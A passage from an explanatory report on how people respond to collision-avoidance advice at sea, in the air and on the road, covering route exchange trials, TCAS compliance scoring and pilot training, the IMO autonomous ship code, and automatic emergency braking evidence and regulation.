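| Scenarios | Route exchange | Average distance when acting | Average CPA after the action | Breaches |
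|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, more open water | No | 4.4 miles | 1.1 miles | 2 |
| Crossing, more open water | Yes | 5.2 miles | 1.3 miles | 8 |
| Meeting and overtaking, confined water | No | 2.4 miles | 0.7 miles | 0 |
| Meeting and overtaking, confined water | Yes | 2.6 miles | 0.9 miles | 3 |

With route exchange, officers acted earlier and passed further apart, but they breached the rules 11 times, compared with 2 without it. Aylward and colleagues considered the data too few for statistical conclusions, but the pattern is plausible. An officer who sees that the other ship plans to turn away in ten minutes may decide that there is no conflict and skip the manoeuvre that the rules require now. This works if the other ship follows its route, but if it has to avoid a fishing boat and nobody updates the broadcast, the officer who skipped the manoeuvre is relying on an outdated plan.

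Seventeen of the 24 participants considered the shared routes trustworthy most of the time or always, but 14 saw a high or extremely high risk that navigators would rely on them too much. Seventeen thought that officers were likely to start judging the risk of collision from the chart display instead of using radar and their eyes. The system was meant for long-range planning, but there is no obvious point at which an officer stops planning and starts avoiding a collision.

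The results also show why counts of close encounters can mislead, since route exchange looked like an improvement when judged only by passing distance. Companies that sell decision support make a similar case for their products. Orca AI, for example, presents the technology as a remedy for late or inappropriate responses under pressure. Makers' claims of fewer close encounters are not independent evidence, since the number of encounters also depends on a ship's routes, the surrounding traffic and the distance that counts as close. A convincing comparison would account for these factors and check whether the officers followed the COLREGs.

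### When officers trust a manoeuvre

Seafarers judge a manoeuvre by more than whether it avoids a collision. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, a study led from Delft University of Technology, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) showed 26 seafarers a simulated ship that they believed was autonomous. An experienced operator, hidden from them, was steering it according to a script. The ship, a 225-metre bulk carrier, had to give way to a container ship approaching from starboard.

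The participants watched four versions. In two of them, the ship turned at the usual time, once to starboard as the rules require and once to port. In the other two, it turned to starboard, once unusually early and once at the last feasible moment. It avoided the container ship every time. After each run, the participants rated their trust at five stages of the encounter.

Trust rose during ordinary sailing, fell when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. It was higher when the ship followed the rules and turned at the usual time. Both early and late turns reduced trust, even though an early turn leaves more room. This fits the Chalmers trial, in which officers often planned the same manoeuvre as AIM but later. If a system advises very early action for safety, officers may delay following the advice.

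Trust also varied greatly between individual seafarers. The type of manoeuvre, the stage and the participants' backgrounds together explained about 34% of the variation in trust, and adding differences between individuals raised this to 77%. The participants only watched, so the experiment does not show whether lower trust would lead an officer to reject advice. They also rated the earlier stages after they knew how the encounter had ended, which may have influenced their answers.

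### Showing the reasons for the advice

In the Chalmers interviews, officers described AIM as a black box and wanted to know why it suggested a particular manoeuvre. An explanation could help an officer notice that the software had chosen the wrong main target or had treated a crossing ship as an overtaking one. The explanation could also take up attention the officer needs for looking outside.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked each of 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, half of them more complex than the others. The displays had four levels of detail, showing different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

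More detail in the display improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without increasing their mental workload. It also offset the loss of understanding that complex traffic usually causes. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned, and the researchers urged caution about using such displays when time is short. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, describes how the displays were developed from observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five.

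Most ship encounters leave time to read an explanation. In the worked example, an extra 20 seconds of reading at 6 miles would reduce the CPA after a 30-degree turn by about 0.03 miles, while five minutes of indecision would reduce it by almost half a mile. An explanation therefore has little effect on the CPA if it settles the officer's doubts, but can reduce it substantially if it starts a long comparison of alternatives.

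In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) describe a second, less encouraging experiment. They gave nautical students and licensed navigators displays that explained the system with labels, diagrams and simulations. The participants preferred the displays that helped them predict what would happen next. But the extra information did not improve every aspect of their awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

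These findings are compatible because an officer can understand a recommendation better and still think less about whether to accept it, especially if a clear explanation makes the advice look well founded. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked navigators to interpret displays, which tested whether they understood the system but not whether they would catch its mistakes while in charge of a ship. A better test would include some wrong advice and compare how often officers rejected it with and without the explanation.

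For now, the best-supported design first shows the preferred manoeuvre, along with the ship it is meant to avoid, the rule it follows and the predicted result. The officer can open more detail when there is time. AIM already does part of this by drawing a line to the main target and offering the play-ahead function.

### Accidents and overreliance

Officers misused information from electronic aids long before software began to recommend manoeuvres. As radar spread after the Second World War, ships that had detected each other by radar still collided, and seafarers began to call these collisions "radar-assisted". In the best known, the liners Andrea Doria and Stockholm collided in an area of fog off Nantucket in 1956, and 51 people died. The ships had detected each other by radar when they were still miles apart. The Andrea Doria's officers expected to pass starboard to starboard and turned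 slightly to port to widen the gap. The Stockholm's officer expected to pass port to port and turned to starboard. As in the worked example, each turn undid the effect of the other.

The owners settled out of court, so no court ruled on how far each crew had misread its radar. Still, the case fits the warning in Rule 7. Each crew could form a plan from its radar but could not tell what the other ship planned, and each acted as if the other crew interpreted the situation the same way.

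AIS removes some of this uncertainty because a ship broadcasts its own course and speed. But the accuracy of the data depends on the sender's equipment and on what its crew has entered, and many small vessels do not broadcast at all. According to Aylward and colleagues' route-exchange study, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, advises using AIS to supplement radar tracking, not replace it. In the Chalmers trial, AIM ran on AIS data alone for technical reasons, and the researchers acknowledged that this did not comply with the COLREGs.

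One of the clearest official findings of overreliance concerns the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose, so the receiver began estimating the position from course and speed, and the autopilot steered by these estimates for more than a day. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system among the probable causes. The officers had other ways to check the position, but the display looked normal and they had little reason to doubt it.

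On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong struck the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the Humber Estuary in England, and one person died, according to *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025) from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The shipping news site Riviera reported MAIB's initial findings that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, that the Solong's master had been alone on watch since 7 a.m., and that the ship was travelling at about 16 knots when it hit the tanker at 9:47.

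Visibility was patchy, between 0.25 and 2 miles, according to Ship Technology. At 16 knots, that left between about one and seven and a half minutes to see and avoid a ship ahead. A collision alarm set to give 24 minutes' warning, as in the Chalmers trial, could have sounded when the tanker was more than 6 miles away. The calculation would also have been unusually reliable, because the tanker was at anchor.

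These initial findings suggest weak lookout, but do not establish that either crew relied too much on radar, AIS or an alarm. MAIB has also drawn a broader conclusion from recent collisions. Its annual report of July 2025 said that "humans do not make good monitors", according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. The branch also found that people can be reluctant to use the functions that would alert them to a developing problem, as Bensalhia (2025) reported in *Human watchkeepers under microscope*.

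That reluctance is the opposite of blind trust in alarms, but it can lead to the same lapse in watchkeeping. On a busy coast, an alarm with wide limits sounds repeatedly for ships that will pass safely, so an officer has good reason to narrow the limits or silence it. If the officer later becomes distracted, neither a person nor an alarm is monitoring nearby ships. New decision support will not help in such a case if the same officer must switch it on and choose sensible limits.

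### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says the code applies to cargo ships and aims to make remotely controlled and autonomous ships as safe as conventional ones. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board.

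According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO intends to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. In December 2026, a working group was due to begin planning a period of practical experience with the code.

The code's relevance to a crewed ship with decision support depends on what counts as autonomous. The IMO earlier divided autonomous ships into four degrees, the first of which included ships with seafarers aboard who use automated processes and decision support. The draft code was narrower. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* explains that the draft covered remotely operated and autonomous ships, even with a crew aboard, and defined an autonomous ship as one with systems designed and proved to control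 it without human assistance.

On that definition, a ship whose software only advises its officer would fall outside the code, while a ship whose software could also carry out the manoeuvres unaided might fall within it, even with a full crew. AIM could complicate this distinction because Weber and colleagues tested it as an advisory system, but an autonomous ship using the software would carry out its preferred suggestion. The COLREGs apply as before to an officer who receives that suggestion as advice.

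## Training crews and measuring whether they follow the advice

Published estimates of how often pilots fail to follow resolution advisories correctly range from 1% to 87%. Differences in airspace and aircraft explain some of this range, but much of it comes from how researchers define a correct response. An airline has to choose a definition before it can judge whether its crews need more training.

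### Two ways to score the same response

Michalski and Drozdowski examined radar recordings from core European airspace covering 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS II issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder can send the details to a ground radar, so the researchers could compare each instruction with what the aircraft did next. They found 1,256 first RAs in 1,084 encounters. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an RA.

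The researchers excluded resolution advisories (RAs) shorter than 8 seconds because these may end before a crew can respond. They also could not score "Monitor vertical speed" RAs, because the transponder message omits the vertical speed limit. That left 1,029 RAs to climb, descend or level off, and three of another type.

Method A checks the aircraft's vertical speed at fixed times, starting 8 seconds after the RA. If the RA is "Climb, climb", a climb of 1,201 to 2,200 feet per minute counts as correct, a slower climb as too weak and any descent as opposite. The score does not depend on what the aircraft was doing when the RA began.

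Method B starts from the aircraft's vertical speed at the time of the RA. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, as TCAS II does, and then assumes a quarter-g acceleration. If the vertical speed has changed by at least the expected amount after eight seconds, the pilot counts as following the RA, even if the aircraft has not yet reached the required vertical speed. Method B also allows an error of 300 feet per minute, because radar data are imprecise, and it distinguishes a weak response from no response.

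Michalski and Drozdowski calculated that aircraft had an average vertical speed of about 2,100 feet per minute when their crews received a "Level off, level off" RA.

| Climb rate 8 seconds later | What the pilot did | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet per minute | Levelled off quickly | Followed | Followed |
| 650 feet per minute | Waited five seconds, then began levelling off at a quarter of g | Opposite | Followed |
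| 1,500 feet per minute | Reduced the climb slowly | Opposite | Weak response |
| 2,100 feet per minute | Nothing | Opposite | No response |
| 2,600 feet per minute | Climbed faster | Opposite | Opposite |

Method A gives the same score to a pilot who makes exactly the response TCAS II is designed for and to one who climbs faster. A pilot who takes the full five seconds to react can pass only if the aircraft was climbing at less than about 1,750 feet per minute when the RA began.

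Method B can understate the danger of a pilot's actions. If the RA is "Climb, climb" and the pilot continues an existing descent, Method B records no response, whereas Method A more accurately records an opposite response.

### How European crews responded

The table gives the results 8 seconds after the RA.

| First RA | Number | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B | Opposite, Method A | Opposite, Method B |
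|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 353 | 42% | 65% | 41% | 0.3% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 406 | 44% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| All | 1,029 | 38% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

If weak responses also count as following, the overall compliance rate under Method B rises to 85%. The same aircraft, measured at the same moment, can therefore have a compliance rate of 38%, 55% or 85%.

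The 38% figure is the best known because the first release of the study, in 2020, used only Method A. FlightGlobal reported it, along with the finding that crews had flown a third of the RAs in the opposite direction. IFALPA and IFATCA repeated both figures and called the trend alarming. The 2022 edition still includes the 38% as one of several results. The figure for opposite responses is misleading because it includes many pilots who were still levelling off. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites EUROCONTROL as finding that crews fail to follow more than 40% of RAs correctly, which fits the 55% from Method B.

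The choice of method does not explain the poor results for climb and descend RAs. By 12 seconds, a pilot who responds as assumed in the design of TCAS II has had time to turn a descent of 1,500 feet per minute into a climb at the same rate. By either method, crews were correctly following only 46 of the 179 climb and descend RAs still in force at that point, or 26%. Under Method B, another 71 crews had responded weakly and 42 had not responded. Crews had not flown the RAs that ended before 12 seconds any better. At 8 seconds, they were following 24% of those RAs, compared with 35% of the ones that continued.

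Crews that were flying level were the least likely to follow an RA. Of the 38 that received an RA to climb or descend, 2 were following it after 8 seconds and 24 had not responded. They may have been reluctant to leave an altitude that a controller had assigned, or they may have had the other aircraft in sight. Crews that were already climbing or descending and received an RA to do so faster followed it in 38% of cases.

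Some of the weak responses to level-off RAs have a more innocent explanation. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay levelling off until they reach their assigned altitude. This still departs from the instruction, but such a pilot may already be planning to stop 1,000 feet from the other aircraft.

The study has little data on the most urgent changes of advice. Only 6 of the 169 second RAs it scored were reversals or orders to climb or descend faster, and crews followed 3 of them, as judged by the stricter Method A.

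### Comparing operators fairly

Under Method B, airline crews correctly followed 59% of RAs, cargo crews 51%, military and other crews 41%, and business jet crews 40%. The figure for military and other crews comes from only 46 RAs, just over half of which were to climb or descend, compared with about a quarter for airlines. All groups find those RAs harder, so the 41% may make these crews look worse than they are. Business jet crews had lower rates than airline crews for every type of RA, so the mix of RAs does not fully explain their lower total.

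The mix of RAs also affects comparisons between aircraft types. Crews of Embraer regional jets followed 72% of their RAs, the highest rate of any large group, while Airbus A320 crews followed 61%. But the Embraer crews received relatively few climb and descend RAs. For level-off RAs alone, the rates were 76% for Embraer crews and 73% for A320 crews. Michalski and Drozdowski found no significant difference between aircraft registered in countries belonging to the European aviation safety system and those registered elsewhere.

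Some crews could not have received an RA. The researchers checked the TCAS status of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. In 696 of them, TCAS was in TA-only mode for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. The researchers attributed most of these cases to crews selecting the wrong mode. In another 1,715 flights, TCAS was broken, switched off or not installed. Together, these were about 1 flight in 50. A pilot may not notice the wrong mode, because traffic still appears on the display. A compliance rate doesn't show the problem either, because these flights produce no RAs to score.

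### Other estimates

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reviewed earlier attempts to measure non-compliance and then surveyed pilots. In the United States, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) used radar data to study in which encounters pilots are less likely to respond, and cited an earlier US estimate of compliance. The table also includes the Boston-area study that Lee and Wolpert used to criticize fixed pilot models.

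| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA studies | Key words in databases | 4% not followed worldwide, 1% in Europe |
| EUROCONTROL survey | Pilots remember not following an RA, or not following it precisely | About 11% not followed |
| European en-route data, 2011 | Wrong vertical speed, no reaction or opposite reaction | 35% not followed, including 3% opposite |
| Earlier US radar estimate | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | Crews followed 41% of climb RAs and 59% of descend RAs |
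| Boston-area study | The response that TCAS II assumes | 13% met the standard, 23% went the opposite way |

The IATA studies can miss events because they count only those that someone described in the words the studies looked for. The Boston-area study can overcount failures to follow the advice, because it counts a pilot who reacts after six seconds as a failure even if the pilot still avoids the other aircraft.

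The US radar test is much looser than either European method, since a climb RA normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute, yet most crews failed it on climb RAs. The closest European figures count both weak and correct responses under Method B, which gives 63% for climb RAs and 68% for descend RAs after 12 seconds. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it suggests that US crews followed fewer of these RAs. The US exception for traffic in sight may explain part of the difference.

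Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 US encounters from 2008 to 2016. Five features directly predicted whether the crew would respond: the direction of the RA, whether it reversed the aircraft's climb or descent, the aircraft's vertical speed, the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, and whether the two were approaching parallel runways. They then simulated dangerous encounters using response rates that depended on these features. The results suggested that standard pilot models may underestimate the risk of collision. Pilots respond least in some of the encounters where they most need to, which an average response rate can hide.

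### Whether a poor response brings aircraft closer

Michalski and Drozdowski also compared crews' responses with the vertical gap at closest approach. They used only encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically and the crew received a single RA.

| Response under Method B | Average gap after a climb RA | Average gap after a descend RA |
|---|---|---|
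| Followed | 625 feet (2 cases) | 393 feet (5 cases) |
| Weak | No cases | 336 feet (3 cases) |
| None | 297 feet (17 cases) | 250 feet (9 cases) |
| Opposite | 129 feet (1 case) | 69 feet (1 case) |

The pattern is what we would expect if following RAs works, but it comes from 38 encounters, and crews followed the RA in only 7 of them. The sample also excludes every encounter that ended with more than 1,000 feet between the aircraft, including any in which a good response created that gap. Nobody knows how far apart the aircraft would have passed without an RA. The simulations of TCAS II are much better evidence that following RAs reduces risk.

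This pattern does not hold for level-off RAs. Under Method A, aircraft whose crews had supposedly done the opposite of an RA to stop climbing passed 872 feet apart on average, compared with 615 feet when crews had followed it. Michalski and Drozdowski explain that many of the "opposite" pilots were levelling off late from a fast climb. The closest approach can also come long after a level-off RA, when the crew's first response no longer has much effect on the gap.

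### Why pilots do not follow RAs

Radar shows an aircraft's movement, but not what its pilots saw, heard or intended. A crew that keeps descending after a "Climb, climb" alert may have missed it, obeyed a controller, reacted to a terrain warning or watched the other aircraft pass safely. The remedy, if one is needed, depends on the reason. Many US RAs involve aircraft at the normal 500-foot spacing, so non-compliance does not necessarily mean that anyone was in danger, as Londner and Moss note.

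The radar data also arrive only about every four seconds, without an exact time for the RA. That makes it hard to tell a pilot who reacted after five seconds from one who took eight.

EUROCONTROL's survey asked pilots directly. Of the 3,800 who responded, 1,387 had experienced at least one RA in the previous five years, and 194 recalled one that they had been unable to follow or had not followed precisely. The most common reasons among the 131 who gave one were:

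- seeing or avoiding the other aircraft by eye (45%)
- an RA that ended before the crew could respond (15%)
- closeness to the ground (11%)
- distrust of the system (5%)
- an approach to parallel or closely spaced runways (5%)
- contradictory instructions from a controller (4%)

EUROCONTROL judged that in about 38% of the cases the crew might have had a legitimate reason for not following the resolution advisory (RA), such as terrain, the aircraft's performance limits or a very short RA. Of the remaining cases, 73% involved a decision based on seeing the other aircraft. This group is the obvious target for training, because even a pilot who has spotted the right aircraft cannot know whether it is about to manoeuvre.

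Pilots placed 46% of the unfollowed RAs they described below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of the followed ones. At that height, pilots are more likely to see other traffic and have less room to descend. The radar study did not find unfollowed RAs concentrated at low altitude, but it scored only 27 RAs below 3,000 feet. It also found poor responses at high altitude, where visual contact is less likely to explain them. Under Method A, only 4 of 28 climb RAs above 29,000 feet counted as followed.

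Under Method B, crews failed to follow 45% of RAs correctly, mostly because they responded too weakly. Without the weak responses, the figure is 15%, which is closer to the survey's estimate of 11%. Many pilots who climbed at 900 feet per minute instead of 1,500 probably remember having followed the RA. The survey was also voluntary and relied on memories up to five years old, so some pilots may have forgotten their mistakes or preferred not to report them.

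### What training should contain

Few pilots can learn to fly RAs from experience. One large European short-haul airline told EUROCONTROL that it had about one RA per 6,500 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends classroom teaching on how TCAS works and what it cannot detect, followed by simulator practice with every type of RA. Pilots should learn to follow the display, never manoeuvre opposite to the RA, notice when the RA weakens, and return promptly to their clearance afterwards. If possible, the RA should come as a surprise, at any point in a simulator session.

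EUROCONTROL's survey found gaps in pilots' training. Only about 30% of pilots had practised RAs that take the aircraft through the other's altitude, and no type of RA had been practised by more than 80%. Nobody reported practising a reversal, but the survey may not have offered that answer, since the published list of answers doesn't include it. More pilots had practised "Climb" than "Level off", even though about 65% of the first RAs in the European radar study were level-offs. The extra practice with climb RAs is justified because crews fly them worse, but a pilot who has practised only climbs and descents may not be ready to stop a fast climb short of the assigned altitude.

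The survey offers some support for simulating RAs without warning. Of the pilots who had followed their RA, 46% said that instructors warned them before a simulated RA, compared with 59% of those who had not. If the two groups did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one survey in a hundred. EUROCONTROL's conclusion that unwarned pilots react better is plausible, but the survey cannot show that the lack of warning was the cause. Airlines that don't warn their pilots may also train them better in other ways, or fly in places where RAs are easier to follow.

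To test whether announcing exercises matters, a large airline could randomly assign pilots to announced or unannounced ones and compare their responses in flight. At one resolution advisory (RA) per 3,300 flights, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 110 RAs a year. Detecting an improvement in compliance from 55% to 70% would take roughly 320 RAs, or three years of data.

### Using flight data without blame

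Most large airlines download data from their aircraft after flights and search it for unusual events, a practice known as flight data monitoring. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that airlines use it to assess every RA, since there are few enough to examine individually. Data from the aircraft avoids many of radar's limitations, and the airline can also ask the crew what happened.

An analyst first checks whether the crew filed a safety report. If they did, the airline can normally discuss the event with them. If not, their identity may be confidential, so a "gatekeeper", the person authorised to contact them, asks them to file one. The analyst then scores the response using Method A or B and attaches the result to the report. IATA and EUROCONTROL let the airline choose the method and provide a spreadsheet for Method B's more complicated calculations. If the aircraft can fly RAs automatically,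 the analyst should also find out whether the crew used that function and, if they disconnected it, why.

If the response needs follow-up, the safety manager watches an animation of the flight with both pilots and, ideally, a training captain. Under the guidance, they should discuss the event positively, as a chance to learn, and the pilots should get extra simulator training if necessary. If the pilots have not filed a report and remain anonymous to the airline, the gatekeeper leads the discussion instead.

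Avoiding punishment helps the airline learn why a crew did not follow an RA. The data may show that the aircraft kept descending, but only the crew can explain that they were watching another aircraft or had misheard the alert. Pilots who expect punishment have a reason to leave that out or not to report at all. The airline would then know how often its crews fail to follow RAs, but not what to change.

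The aircraft's data also cover only one side of the encounter. For serious cases, the guidance recommends asking the air traffic control provider for radar data on the other aircraft and the controller's instructions. Airlines should track the number of RAs per flight and per flight hour. A rise in level-off RAs may mean that crews are approaching their assigned altitudes too fast. Reducing vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute or less in the last 1,000 feet prevents some of these RAs.

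### Measuring drivers' responses

A compliance rate makes less sense for drivers, because a forward collision warning does not tell them what to do. A crash was imminent or possible in only 8% of the warnings that Seaman and colleagues rated. A driver who braked for those and ignored the rest would have a compliance rate of 8%, even though each response was sensible.

Drivers who have already seen the hazard can also brake before the warning, so measurement has to start a few seconds earlier and record where the driver was looking, whether a foot was already on the brake and whether both hands were free to steer. How quickly a distracted driver looks back at the road is probably the best single measure, since Forkenbrock and colleagues found that the type of alert mainly affected how soon drivers looked up. A driver who was already watching the car ahead may be right to do nothing.

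Drivers also have no equivalent of the airline's debriefing. A car could record the warning and the driver's response, but someone would have to review the traffic situation to tell whether the driver ignored a danger or correctly dismissed a needless alert.

### A protocol for operators

An airline or other aircraft operator could judge its own crews' responses as follows:

1. Find every RA in the flight data, whether or not the crew reported it. Check separately for flights with TCAS off or in the wrong mode.
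2. Score each response with Method B at 8 and 12 seconds. Also flag any aircraft that was still moving in a direction the RA prohibited, since Method B may record this only as a weak response or none.
3. Ask the crew what they saw and heard before deciding why they responded as they did. Obtain radar data on the other aircraft if the response was opposite or absent.
4. Classify each deviation as justified, as a problem with equipment or procedures, or as a training need. A crew that climbed too slowly because of an engine failure does not belong in the same group as one that decided to rely on its eyes.
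5. Compare results only within the same type of RA, and publish the counts with the percentages. If 11 of 20 crews respond correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.
6. Discuss the event with the crew without blame, and use the most common errors in unannounced simulator exercises for all pilots.
7. Keep the same scoring method when measuring again. Switching from Method A to Method B would have raised the European compliance rate from 38% to 55% without any pilot flying differently.

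## Deciding when the machine should act itself

Training can improve pilots' responses, but European crews correctly followed only 55% of their resolution advisories (RAs), even by the more lenient scoring method. An autopilot could follow RAs more consistently, but it could also follow a bad one. Similarly, a car that brakes by itself will sometimes brake when there is no hazard. Designers should therefore let the machine act when they expect late, absent or wrong human responses to cause more harm than automatic action would, including action on bad alerts.

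### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's collision system gives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 concern a real threat. If the system only warns, drivers fail to avoid the collision in 30% of the real cases, so 6 collisions happen. Automatic braking fails in 10% of the real cases, which leaves 2 collisions, but it also brakes needlessly 980 times. It is still better than a warning alone if one needless braking in 1,000 causes an equally serious collision, which brings its total to about 3, but worse if one in 200 does, which brings it to about 7.

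The designer can change this result by delaying the automatic braking. Suppose an extra second's delay prevents 90% of the needless braking, but the system then fails in 15% of real cases. Even if one needless braking in 200 causes a collision, the total is about 3.5 collisions, compared with 6 for the warning alone.

In 2012, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan used probability theory to challenge the principle that a person must always have final authority. They argued that a machine should sometimes take control on its own initiative, particularly when the person has too little time to act. Inagaki had earlier studied engine failures during take-off and concluded that neither the pilot nor the automation should have authority in every situation.

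A machine cannot easily determine why a person has not acted. A driver who hasn't braked may not have seen the hazard, or may be about to steer around it. If a camera shows that the driver is looking at a phone, the first explanation is more likely and the case for automatic braking is stronger. Overriding an action that seems wrong requires stronger evidence than acting when the person has done nothing, because a person who is already manoeuvring may have information the machine lacks.

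Handing over execution can also be a matter of degree. Sheridan's scale of automation includes systems that act only if the person approves and systems that act unless the person objects in time. Inagaki and colleagues added a level at which the machine announces its action and carries it out at once. Giving a ship's officer a minute to object can add little risk, but a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres for every second that braking is delayed.

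### The time that automatic braking saves

At 100 kilometres per hour (27.8 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stopped vehicle covers about 42 metres before braking. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes another 64 metres. The driver needs about 106 metres, or 3.8 seconds, of warning. If the warning comes at that distance but the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car hits the vehicle at about 66 kilometres per hour.

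Automatic brakes need only the 64 metres of braking distance, so they can wait until 2.3 seconds before impact. During the extra 1.5 seconds, the vehicle ahead may turn off or the driver may respond.

At high speed, however, the brakes have to act while an attentive driver could still steer around the obstacle. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Braking to a stop must begin 1.2 seconds before impact at 50 kilometres per hour, and 2.3 seconds before at 100. The driver could therefore still swerve for about 0.3 seconds after braking has to begin at 50 kilometres per hour, and for about 1.4 seconds at 100. A system that has to avoid every collision at 100 kilometres per hour will sometimes brake for drivers who were about to steer clear.

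### How many crashes warnings and brakes prevent

Three studies compared crash rates with and without these systems. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied cars in 2017. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool their data, published a much larger study in 2022. Eric Teoh, also of IIHS, studied large trucks in 2021. The table shows the reduction in crashes in which the equipped vehicle hit the one ahead.

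| Study | Vehicles | Warning alone | With automatic emergency braking (AEB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, 2017 | Cars | 27% | 50% |
| PARTS, 2022 | Cars | 16% | 49% |
| Teoh, 2021 | Large trucks | 44% | 41% |

Adding automatic emergency braking (AEB) to cars has a large benefit. In the PARTS figures, warnings alone would leave 84 of every 100 such crashes, and adding AEB would prevent another 33. The brakes may not account for all of that difference, because cars with only a warning may also have had older sensors. PARTS reported in 2025 that the reduction with AEB was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

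The truck results are an exception. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings than other drivers do, and a heavy truck needs more distance to stop, so an early warning is more valuable. The small difference between 44% and 41% does not show that automatic braking makes trucks less safe, but it suggests that the benefit of letting the machine act depends on who would otherwise respond.

### The US braking rule

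In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives the main requirements. In tests, the vehicle must avoid hitting another vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour). The system must also apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

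NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers a year longer. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some trade publications described the extension as already decided. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal also includes procedures for checking that a system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

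NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The agency had estimated that the rule would each year save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* puts the estimated cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion.

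The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. The association's *Statement on NHTSA's rejection of automatic emergency braking petition* predicted "aggressive and unpredictable braking". Carmakers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but the steering calculation partly supports their objection. A car that must avoid every test collision at 62 miles per hour has to brake early, when its evidence is weaker and the driver has more options.

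The test results do not settle that dispute, because a car that stops too late in a test may still brake needlessly on the road. NHTSA would also need to know how often the systems brake without cause. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, the agency is inviting data on the dangers of unexpected braking.

### Unwanted braking and drivers' adaptation

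Most evidence on unwanted braking comes from complaints. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle ahead. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane and that the investigation is still open. An opinion article in the same truckers' magazine, *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after its brakes engaged needlessly.

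These cases show that unwanted braking can be dangerous, but complaint counts can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because nobody knows how many events drivers didn't report or how many miles they drove. In the more informative truck study by Svenson and colleagues, false activations were a far larger share of automatic braking with one brand than with the other, so the harm from bad alerts can differ greatly between products that do the same job.

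Cicchino's study also found that cars with both a warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often than cars with neither, while cars with a warning alone were hit 13% less often. Some of the extra crashes may have followed needless braking, and others justified braking that was too sudden for the driver behind. A fair estimate of AEB's benefit has to subtract these crashes, whatever their cause.

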